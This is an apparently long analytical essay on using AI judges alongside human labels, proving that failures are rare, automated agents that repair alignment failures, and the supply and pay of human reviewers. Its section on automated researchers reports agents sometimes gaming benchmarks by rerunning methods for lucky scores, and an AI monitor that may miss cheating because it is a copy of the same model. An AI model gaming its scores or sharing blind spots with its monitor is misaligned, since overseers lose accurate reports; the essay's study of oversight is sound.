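With a million letters, the first term is practically zero, so only the human term limits precision. For a standard error of 0.01 (one percentage point), the variance must be 0.0001. If Var(Y − f) is 0.05, meaning the AI and the clerks disagree on about one letter in 20, the insurer needs 0.05/0.0001 = 500 labels. If a better judge reduces Var(Y − f) to 0.01, the insurer needs 100 labels. Without an AI judge, it would need 1,600.

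These numbers stay the same if the insurer sends a billion letters instead. But a larger firm has more to lose from a wrong estimate and may want a more precise one. Suppose the damage from a wrong estimate is proportional to volume and to the square of the error. The number of labels that minimises the combined cost of damage and labelling then grows with the square root of volume, so a hundred times as many letters would justify ten times as many labels. Reducing Var(Y − f) from 0.05 to 0.01 would cut the best number of labels by 55%.

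An AI judge can also make an estimate less precise. If 2% of letters contain an error and the insurer wants to measure that share, 196 human labels alone would give a standard error of 0.01. With a judge that disagrees with the clerks on 5% of letters, the insurer would need 500 human labels for the same standard error, by the formula above. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a weight that reduces the judge's influence when its verdicts don't help.

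The human labels have to be independent of the AI's verdicts too. If clerks can see a verdict and copy it, Y − f is zero for every letter and the estimate looks perfectly precise. Yin and colleagues point out that methods for choosing which items to label usually assume that labellers will make an effort. Their own method uses a single budget to decide both which items people should label and how many planted errors to include.

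*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) estimates error rates without any human labels, using several AI judgements of the same items. This works if the judges' errors are unrelated once the method has accounted for features such as how hard an item is. In a simple version, two judges are each wrong on 2% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on about 4% of the questions, and the insurer can work backwards to the 2% error rate. If they share half their errors, they disagree on only 2%, and the insurer would wrongly conclude that each has a 1% error rate. The paper recommends human labels when the errors may be related, and the results from Kim and colleagues suggest that they often are.

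### Proving that failures are rare

Better AI needs more human labels when the question is whether failures are rare enough. If a share p of outputs fail, the chance of seeing no failure in n random checks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about

3/n

with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Random checks with no failure | Cost at $5 a check |
|---|---|---|
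| 1% | 300 | $1,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $15,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $150,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | $1.5 million |

Proving an error rate ten times lower takes ten times as many checks. Volume doesn't appear in the formula, but it can affect the error rate a firm needs to prove. If the insurer wants to be sure that fewer than 1,000 customers a month get a wrong letter, it has to show an error rate below 0.1% when it sends a million letters a month and below 0.001% when it sends 100 million.

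These are minimum numbers, because they apply only if the reviewers find no failures. One failure in 3,000 checks raises the upper limit on the system's failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%, which is above the 0.1% the insurer allows. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half of the insurer's limit, would get through 3,000 checks without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a system would need a true failure rate of about a sixtieth of the limit. The reviewers must also recognise every failure. If they catch only 80%, the insurer needs 3,750 checks instead of 3,000.

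An AI checker could screen millions of outputs for failures, but finding none is convincing only if the checker would have caught them. The insurer can test this by planting errors, as it did with its clerks. If the checker flags 90% of planted errors and real failures resemble them, finding none in a million letters is strong evidence that failures are rare. But if the checker is prone to the same kind of error as the first AI, it will miss those errors however many letters it reads, and only human checks will reveal them.

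### How many labels an AI judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that an AI judge no more accurate than the model it judges can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, no matter how many outputs it evaluates.

The number of labels saved depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The best possible method needs 1 − ρ² times as many labels as people would need alone, and the paper shows that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the AI it checks. Suppose the insurer's AI gets 98% of a million letters right, and the judge's verdicts are also right 98% of the time. At best, the judge flags all 20,000 wrong letters and makes all its own mistakes on good ones, so it flags 40,000 letters, only half of which are wrong. People still have to find out what share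 of the flags are correct, and the insurer needs 51% as many labels as it would without the judge.

An AI judge that agrees with experts on 98% of answers can still misstate a model's score by up to 2 points in either direction, so it may rank two models in the wrong order even if their true scores are almost 4 points apart.

On two public benchmarks, the savings almost always stayed below half and were often much smaller. This held even for some judges stronger than the model they judged. The clear exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would change how often the theorem's premises hold, but not the theorem itself.

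The premise about accuracy fits a developer testing its newest model, because the developer may have no better AI to use as a judge. An insurer that writes letters with a cheap model can use a stronger one as the judge. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could cut the number of human labels needed to a quarter, and a judge that makes a tenth as many could cut it to a twentieth. The same applies where checking is easier than doing the work. For instance, running a program's tests can be much more reliable than writing the program.

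The theorem also assumes that people choose which outputs to label at random. Suppose the judge above misses 10% of wrong letters, and its other mistakes are false alarms. Clerks who choose letters at random need 56% as many labels as they would without the judge. If they put 29% of their reading into the 3.6% of letters that the judge flagged, and weight the results to correct for this, they need about 20% as many. By my calculation, much of the limit in this example therefore comes from choosing letters at random. This advantage depends on the judge rarely missing errors. If it misses half of them, clerks need 60% as many labels even with the better sampling. Dorner and colleagues tested a related method that splits the questions into groups, and for the strongest models the judge still rarely saved more than half the labels.

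### When to pass an output to a person

The choice of what people label can also depend on the results so far. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a firm wants to decide between two possible failure rates at the lowest cost. For each output, it can buy an AI verdict, ask a person directly, or ask a person after seeing the AI's verdict. The firm tracks how well the evidence fits each rate and stops once one fits clearly better.

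Suppose the insurer wants to know whether 1% or 2% of its letters are wrong. A clerk is twice as likely to find an error in a given letter if the rate is 2%, so each confirmed error doubles the odds in favour of 2%. A flag from an AI judge that flags 80% of wrong letters and 5% of good ones raises those odds by only 13%. But a flagged letter has a 14% to 25% chance of being wrong, so a clerk who reads it will often learn something. For an unflagged letter the chance is less than half a percent, and reading it will hardly ever change the result.

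Unlike in selective review, the clerk reads a flagged letter mainly to learn about all the others, and she stops as soon as the answer is clear.

In simulations that varied the price of human review, the method cost up to 36% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. As the required certainty rose, it cost up to 39% less. The savings were largest when human review was moderately priced. The method used almost only people when they were cheap and almost only AI when people were very expensive. It also requires knowing how the AI's verdicts relate to the truth. Ham and colleagues suggest learning this from a pilot sample that both the AI and people judge, so a firm that relies almost entirely on AI still has to pay for some human labels at the start.

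### AI researchers that repair other models

AI checkers can also correct the system itself. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias in language models, with little human help. A larger study from Anthropic followed in August 2026.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 repair ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and see its benchmark scores. The agents couldn't see the test questions, and they weren't told about a separate benchmark used to check whether the repairs carried over. The best method improved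 the score on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, and gave them up to eight hours. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could try about 150 methods per failure and keep the best. Picking the highest of so many noisy scores also makes the chosen method look better than it is. On deception, Anthropic reports that the AI methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with an average of 20% for six human proposals. But the best AI method did only 20% better than the best human one, so much of the difference comes from comparing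 the best AI method with the average human proposal.

The researchers also started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting computing time for training, which is roughly the cost of six and a half hours of a researcher's time. For this kind of work, where a benchmark gives a score within an hour or so, one more human idea seems to be worth very little.

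A weaker model could also repair a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its safety training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning method used about 2,400 training examples. But these scores came from automated audits, and in the study's main audits a Claude model both posed the situations and judged the answers. If Claude models overlook some of the same faults, the repair would leave those faults in place and the score would not reflect them.

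The tests for side effects were too small to rule out real harm. Each repaired model answered 200 to 300 questions in each of three areas, and the researchers rejected a method only if scores fell by clearly more than chance would explain. With so few questions, a drop of up to about 11 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. More test questions would have shown whether those losses were real.

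The agents also cheated sometimes. An AI monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those 39, an agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result. The monitor, like the agents, was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so the true number could be higher.

The agents still depended on people to choose which behaviour counted as a failure and to read about 25 questions and 25 answers from each benchmark before accepting it. Each failure had three to five benchmarks of about 200 questions each, and these guided around 150 attempts at a repair. Correcting a faulty question therefore makes the score of every later attempt more accurate, while proposing a method adds only one more attempt.

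This division of labour requires a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues warn that new or very rare failures may not have one. Someone has to notice such a failure before any agent can work on it, and random checks are an inefficient way to find very rare ones.

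## The supply and price of people who can correct AI

Random checks, precise labels and new benchmarks all need people who can tell when an AI is wrong. If such people become scarce, one more hour of their time can become far more valuable even if the AI and its errors stay the same.

When the insurer's error rate is 0.5%, the riskiest tenth of its letters contains 60% of the errors. A clerk who earns $60 an hour and reads 12 letters an hour costs the usual $5 a letter. An hour spent on the risky letters prevents $288 of damage, while an hour on the others prevents about $21. Reading all 100,000 risky letters takes 8,333 hours a month.

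If clerks can supply 9,000 hours, they read every risky letter, and one more hour would be worth only $21. If they can supply 8,000, one more hour would be worth $288, and insurers competing for clerks could push pay up towards that figure. The insurer is worse off with 8,000 hours because its clerks prevent less damage and may cost more.

Pay can also stay low even when the work is very valuable. If the loss per error doubled, an hour on the risky letters would prevent $576 of damage, but clerks would still earn about $60 as long as plenty of people could do the job. So a high price may mean that reviewers are scarce, that their work has become more valuable, or both.

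### How people learn to review

Catalini and colleagues expect reviewers to become scarce because people learn to check work by doing it. A clerk who has written a thousand letters knows where deductibles tend to go wrong. If the AI writes all the routine letters, new clerks never get that practice, a problem that Catalini and colleagues call the missing junior loop. In their model, the stock of human experience, S, grows each year by

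δ × T_e^γ × (T_m + σ × T_sim)^(1−γ) − d × S

T_e is time spent on education, T_m on routine work and T_sim on simulated practice. σ measures how realistic the simulation is, γ how much theory matters, δ how fast people learn and d how fast experience disappears.

If γ is 0.5 and AI reduces juniors' routine work from eight hours a day to two, the stock of experience eventually halves. If juniors also spend five hours a day on simulated cases that are 80% as useful as real ones, the stock falls by only 13%.

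This equation assumes that people gain no experience from checking the AI's work. That seems too pessimistic for a clerk who traces wrong deductibles back to their source, since she might learn more about errors this way than by writing routine letters herself. But if she approves most drafts at a glance, the assumption may be close to the truth.

Firms could also create new ways to train people. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, point out that firms can't all rely on hiring people who gained their experience elsewhere. They expect new versions of medical residencies, apprenticeships and flight simulators if trained experts are valuable enough. An insurer may still train too few clerks, because a competitor can hire them once they are skilled.

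A shortage also makes each check more expensive. Catalini and colleagues assume that experienced reviewers work faster, but that their pay may rise more than their speed does. If a reviewer takes half as long and charges three times as much per hour, the check costs 50% more.

### How long a shortage takes to appear

*Execution and Evaluation* has a similar model that shows the timing more clearly. Gan distinguishes execution, such as drafting a letter, from evaluation, such as deciding whether the letter is right. The number of senior evaluators changes as follows:

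next year's seniors = (1 − leaving rate) × this year's seniors + promotion rate × novices hired L years ago

L is the time it takes to become senior. Suppose that is ten years, that 3.3% of seniors leave each year (a rate Gan uses for illustration), and that firms permanently hire 20% fewer novices:

| Years after hiring falls | Senior evaluators (100 at the start) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 94 |
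| 30 | 90 |
| 50 | 85 |
| Eventually | 80 |

The number of senior evaluators does not change for ten years, and half of the eventual decline takes about another 21 years. This is too slow to explain why reviewers might be expensive today. The decline is also small compared with plausible changes in demand. If the need for senior evaluators grew by 5% a year, it would rise by 165% in 20 years, while their number fell by 6%.

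The quality of reviewers may matter more than their number. In Gan's model, people who have done less execution work are worse evaluators, so firms could employ as many seniors as before and still catch fewer errors. Other theories, such as Garicano's model of how firms organise knowledge, predict no such decline. In his model, people become experts by investing in learning that is separate from junior work, and automating routine problems may make it more worthwhile to learn to solve hard ones.

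Existing data can't show which theory is right, because the people who started work after ChatGPT's release aren't senior yet. Gan could test only earlier steps of the argument. He used a language model to score all 19,265 task descriptions in the US occupational database O\*NET by how much they involve execution. Insurance underwriters, for example, have an execution share of only 30%. On a sample of 200 tasks, the scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average judgement of four people, although those four often disagreed with one another.

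Among white-collar occupations, those with an execution share 10 percentage points higher had about 7% lower employment growth between 2019 and 2025. This is weak evidence that AI is replacing people who produce work and sparing those who judge it, because the same pattern existed in 2012–2016, before ChatGPT, and Gan found no clear change after 2022. When he compared occupations within the same broad group, such as management or office support, the difference shrank to about 1.4%, which could be due to chance.

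Gan also looked for signs that younger workers in execution-heavy jobs had done worse since 2022, and found none. But the test measured only whether people already in the labour force had a job, so it couldn't detect firms hiring fewer juniors into a particular occupation, which would eventually reduce the number of reviewers.

### Experts who train their replacements

Catalini and colleagues' second argument, which they call the codifier's curse, is that people who are already experts reduce the need for their own work when their corrections are recorded. When a clerk fixes an unusual letter and the insurer records what she did, the insurer gains an example for training its AI. The more often this happens, the fewer unusual letters she needs to fix.

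Experts may agree to train an AI system that will reduce their own earnings. Suppose there are 1,000 specialists in marine insurance, and an AI developer needs corrections from any 50 of them to train a system that will cost every specialist $200,000 in future earnings. The developer offers $40,000 to each specialist it hires. A specialist who refuses will probably lose the $200,000 anyway, because the developer can hire someone else, so her best choice is to accept. If 50 accept, the specialists as a group receive $2 million and lose $200 million.

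The example depends on the specialists being interchangeable. Someone with rare knowledge could demand more, and a professional body that controlled the records could bargain for all its members. The example also depends on the recorded corrections staying useful. New laws and new kinds of policy create cases that no old correction covers, so an AI may need experts for as long as the work keeps changing.

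The two arguments imply opposite effects on pay. If firms stop training juniors, fewer people will be able to review, which pushes pay up. But pay falls if experts' corrections train the AI to work without them, because firms then need fewer reviewers. Catalini and colleagues present both as threats to human oversight, and both could be, but together they don't predict whether reviewers will be well paid.

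There may be reason to be careful with high pay for system corrections. A correction that prevents errors in a billion future outputs may be worth a lot now because nobody will have to make it again. A specialist who earns $150 an hour this year may be receiving part of what her knowledge would otherwise have earned her over many years.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The first premise of the training argument is that firms hire fewer juniors. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026, and ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do.

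Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

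Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Both results fit the idea that AI is replacing the work juniors learn from.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for how much education occupations require, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. The sample contains few very small firms and has a larger share of people in exposed occupations than the economy as a whole.

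Gan describes another study, by Hosseini and Lichtinger, that uses résumé data for about 65 million US workers to compare firms instead of occupations. At firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI, junior employment fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023. The decline again came from slower hiring, and senior employment didn't change noticeably. Firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in other ways, though, so this study doesn't settle whether AI caused the decline either.

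### Remote work as another explanation

Remote work might explain much of the decline. Junior workers need more supervision than experienced ones, as The Irish Times (2026) notes, so firms may prefer to hire experienced people when staff work from home. The jobs people can do from home are largely the same ones that AI can help with.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tried to separate the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring, using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. Fortune (2026) reports that the share of new hires who were juniors had fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries. Gan reports that when Lambert and Schindler included both AI exposure and remote work in the same analysis, the apparent effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared, while the effect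 of remote work remained.

The timing of the fall in junior hiring may also be evidence against AI as the cause. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says the fall started about six months before ChatGPT's release. A New York Fed analysis cited in the same article linked rising unemployment among young graduates to remote work and found that AI didn't explain it.

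Brynjolfsson and colleagues disagree, because their gap remains when they control for remote work using data that Lambert and Schindler gave them. But the two groups measure different things. Lambert and Schindler study hiring in four countries up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues study how many young people US firms employed up to June 2026. An effect of AI that grew in the last few months would be easier to see in the US payroll data, but so would a problem specific to that sample.

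The reason graduates aren't hired matters less for the supply of future reviewers than for the debate about AI and jobs, because a graduate whom no insurer hires doesn't learn to check claims, whether the reason is AI or remote work. But if remote work is responsible, firms could recover by supervising juniors better, and wider use of AI needn't make the shortage worse.

The 19% gap is also a poor forecast of how many reviewers will be missing. Many young workers would have left the occupation before becoming senior, and some who weren't hired may enter it later.

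### Doctors who work without AI after getting used to it

Trained reviewers may lose skill if they rely on AI. The best-known evidence is a study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Afterwards, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the system, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after doctors had got used to having it.

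They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer:

| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop of 6 percentage points in examinations without AI is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

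But other things changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have been different, although the result held after adjusting for age and sex. In the last row of the table, doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, even though AI usually increases detection in trials. Lost skill could explain both declines, but so could busier clinics or healthier patients.

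The study had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks, and might recover quickly if they worked without it for a while.

If insurance clerks lost skill to the same degree, they would catch about 63% of wrong letters instead of 80%. At an error rate of 2%, a review would be worth $7.60 instead of $11. An hour of the average clerk's time would be worth less, but the insurer would have more reason to pay extra for a clerk who could still catch 80%.

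### When automation raises pay

Past automation gives some idea of how reviewers' pay might change. Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise*, studied 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. They found that wages rose and employment fell when automation removed an occupation's less expert tasks, while wages fell and employment rose when it removed the more expert ones.

Two kinds of clerk illustrate this. Computers took over routine tasks from both:

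| 1980–2018 | What people still did | Real hourly wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Solving problems in the accounts | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | Counting and stocking goods | −13% | +175% |

After computers took over the simple bookkeeping, accounting clerks needed more expertise, and fewer people qualified. Inventory clerks no longer had to do the calculations that had required training, so more people could do the job. In both cases, automation changed the number of qualified people as well as the demand for their work. Across all the occupations, wages rose by 18% when the expertise required rose by one standard deviation.

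Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in accounting jobs. If businesses needed only a limited amount of accounting, they would employ fewer clerks as clerks became more productive. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming that demand responds strongly to lower prices.

Correction can resemble either kind of clerk's work. Autor and Thompson note that proofreading is one of a professor's less expert tasks but an expert task for an editorial assistant. Suppose the insurer's AI learns to get ordinary deductibles right, and clerks mostly correct letters about disputed claims. Fewer people can do this, so these clerks are in a similar position to the accounting clerks. If the AI instead shows each figure next to the relevant line of the policy, almost anyone can check it, and pay is more likely to fall.

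Better AI probably makes most correction work more like the accounting case, because the errors that are easy to spot tend to disappear first. Hourly pay would then rise for a smaller group of people. The higher pay wouldn't mean that checking any given letter had become more valuable, just as accounting clerks' higher pay doesn't mean that each ledger entry matters more than it did in 1980.

Recent evidence on juniors doesn't fit the theory well. Autor and Thompson expect AI to take over the basic programming that junior engineers were hired for. This should lower their pay and perhaps increase their number, since people with less technical skill could enter the field. So far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues have found fewer young workers in occupations exposed to AI and little change in base pay. Pay may be slow to change, or AI may be reducing demand for junior work so much that easier entry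 hardly matters.

### What AI developers pay for corrections

AI developers also buy human judgement directly, usually through firms that recruit people to write, label and correct training data. In the early years of ChatGPT, much of this work was cheap. *Time* reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya who labelled toxic text for OpenAI took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI paid much more than that for their work, at a contract rate of $12.50 an hour to their employer, Sama.

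By 2025, developers were paying far more for specialists such as doctors, lawyers and programmers. Mercor, which recruits them, said in October of that year that it had more than 30,000 experts, who earned an average of more than $85 an hour and a total of over $1.5 million a day. At $85 an hour, $1.5 million pays for about 17,600 hours, or an average of 35 minutes a day per expert. So the high hourly rate doesn't mean that most of them earned a living this way.

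Total spending was also large. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, another supplier, had made more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024, compared with $870 million at its competitor Scale AI. But revenue would double whether developers bought twice as many hours at the same price or the same number at twice the price. It also includes the share that the supplier keeps.

Generalists did less well. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had laid off about 500 of the people who trained its chatbot, Grok. The company said it would hire ten times as many specialists. Two months later, according to news reports, Mercor ended a project on which thousands of people had earned $21 an hour and offered them similar work at $16.

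This change in who does the work makes average pay misleading. Suppose a developer employs 90 generalists at $20 an hour and 10 specialists at $100, for an average of $28. It then moves to 50 of each, and cuts generalists' pay to $16 and specialists' to $90. Average pay rises to $53, although both groups earn less per hour.

Even an accurate price shows only part of what a correction is worth. A developer keeps buying hours of correction until the next hour is worth only what it costs, so the price roughly reflects what the developer expects to gain from the last hour, which may be worth far less than the average one. That expectation may be wrong, and it leaves out benefits and harms to everyone else. The price also depends on what people could earn elsewhere, so a surgeon won't label data for $16 an hour even if her labels would barely improve the model.

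To tell scarcity from rising value, it helps to compare pay and hours for the same kind of work over time:

| Pay | Hours bought | Most likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Buyers value the work more |
| Up | Down | Fewer people can or will do it |
| Down | Up | More people can or will do it |
| Down | Down | Buyers value the work less |

The reports about xAI and Mercor put generalists closest to the last row, though the reports cover different companies and only a few months. Specialists are harder to place. Developers clearly bought more of their time, but an average of $85 across many professions doesn't show whether a doctor or lawyer earned more for the same task than a year earlier. If specialists' pay held steady while their hours grew, developers may have found more uses for them and more of them to hire, without an additional hour of their work becoming more valuable.
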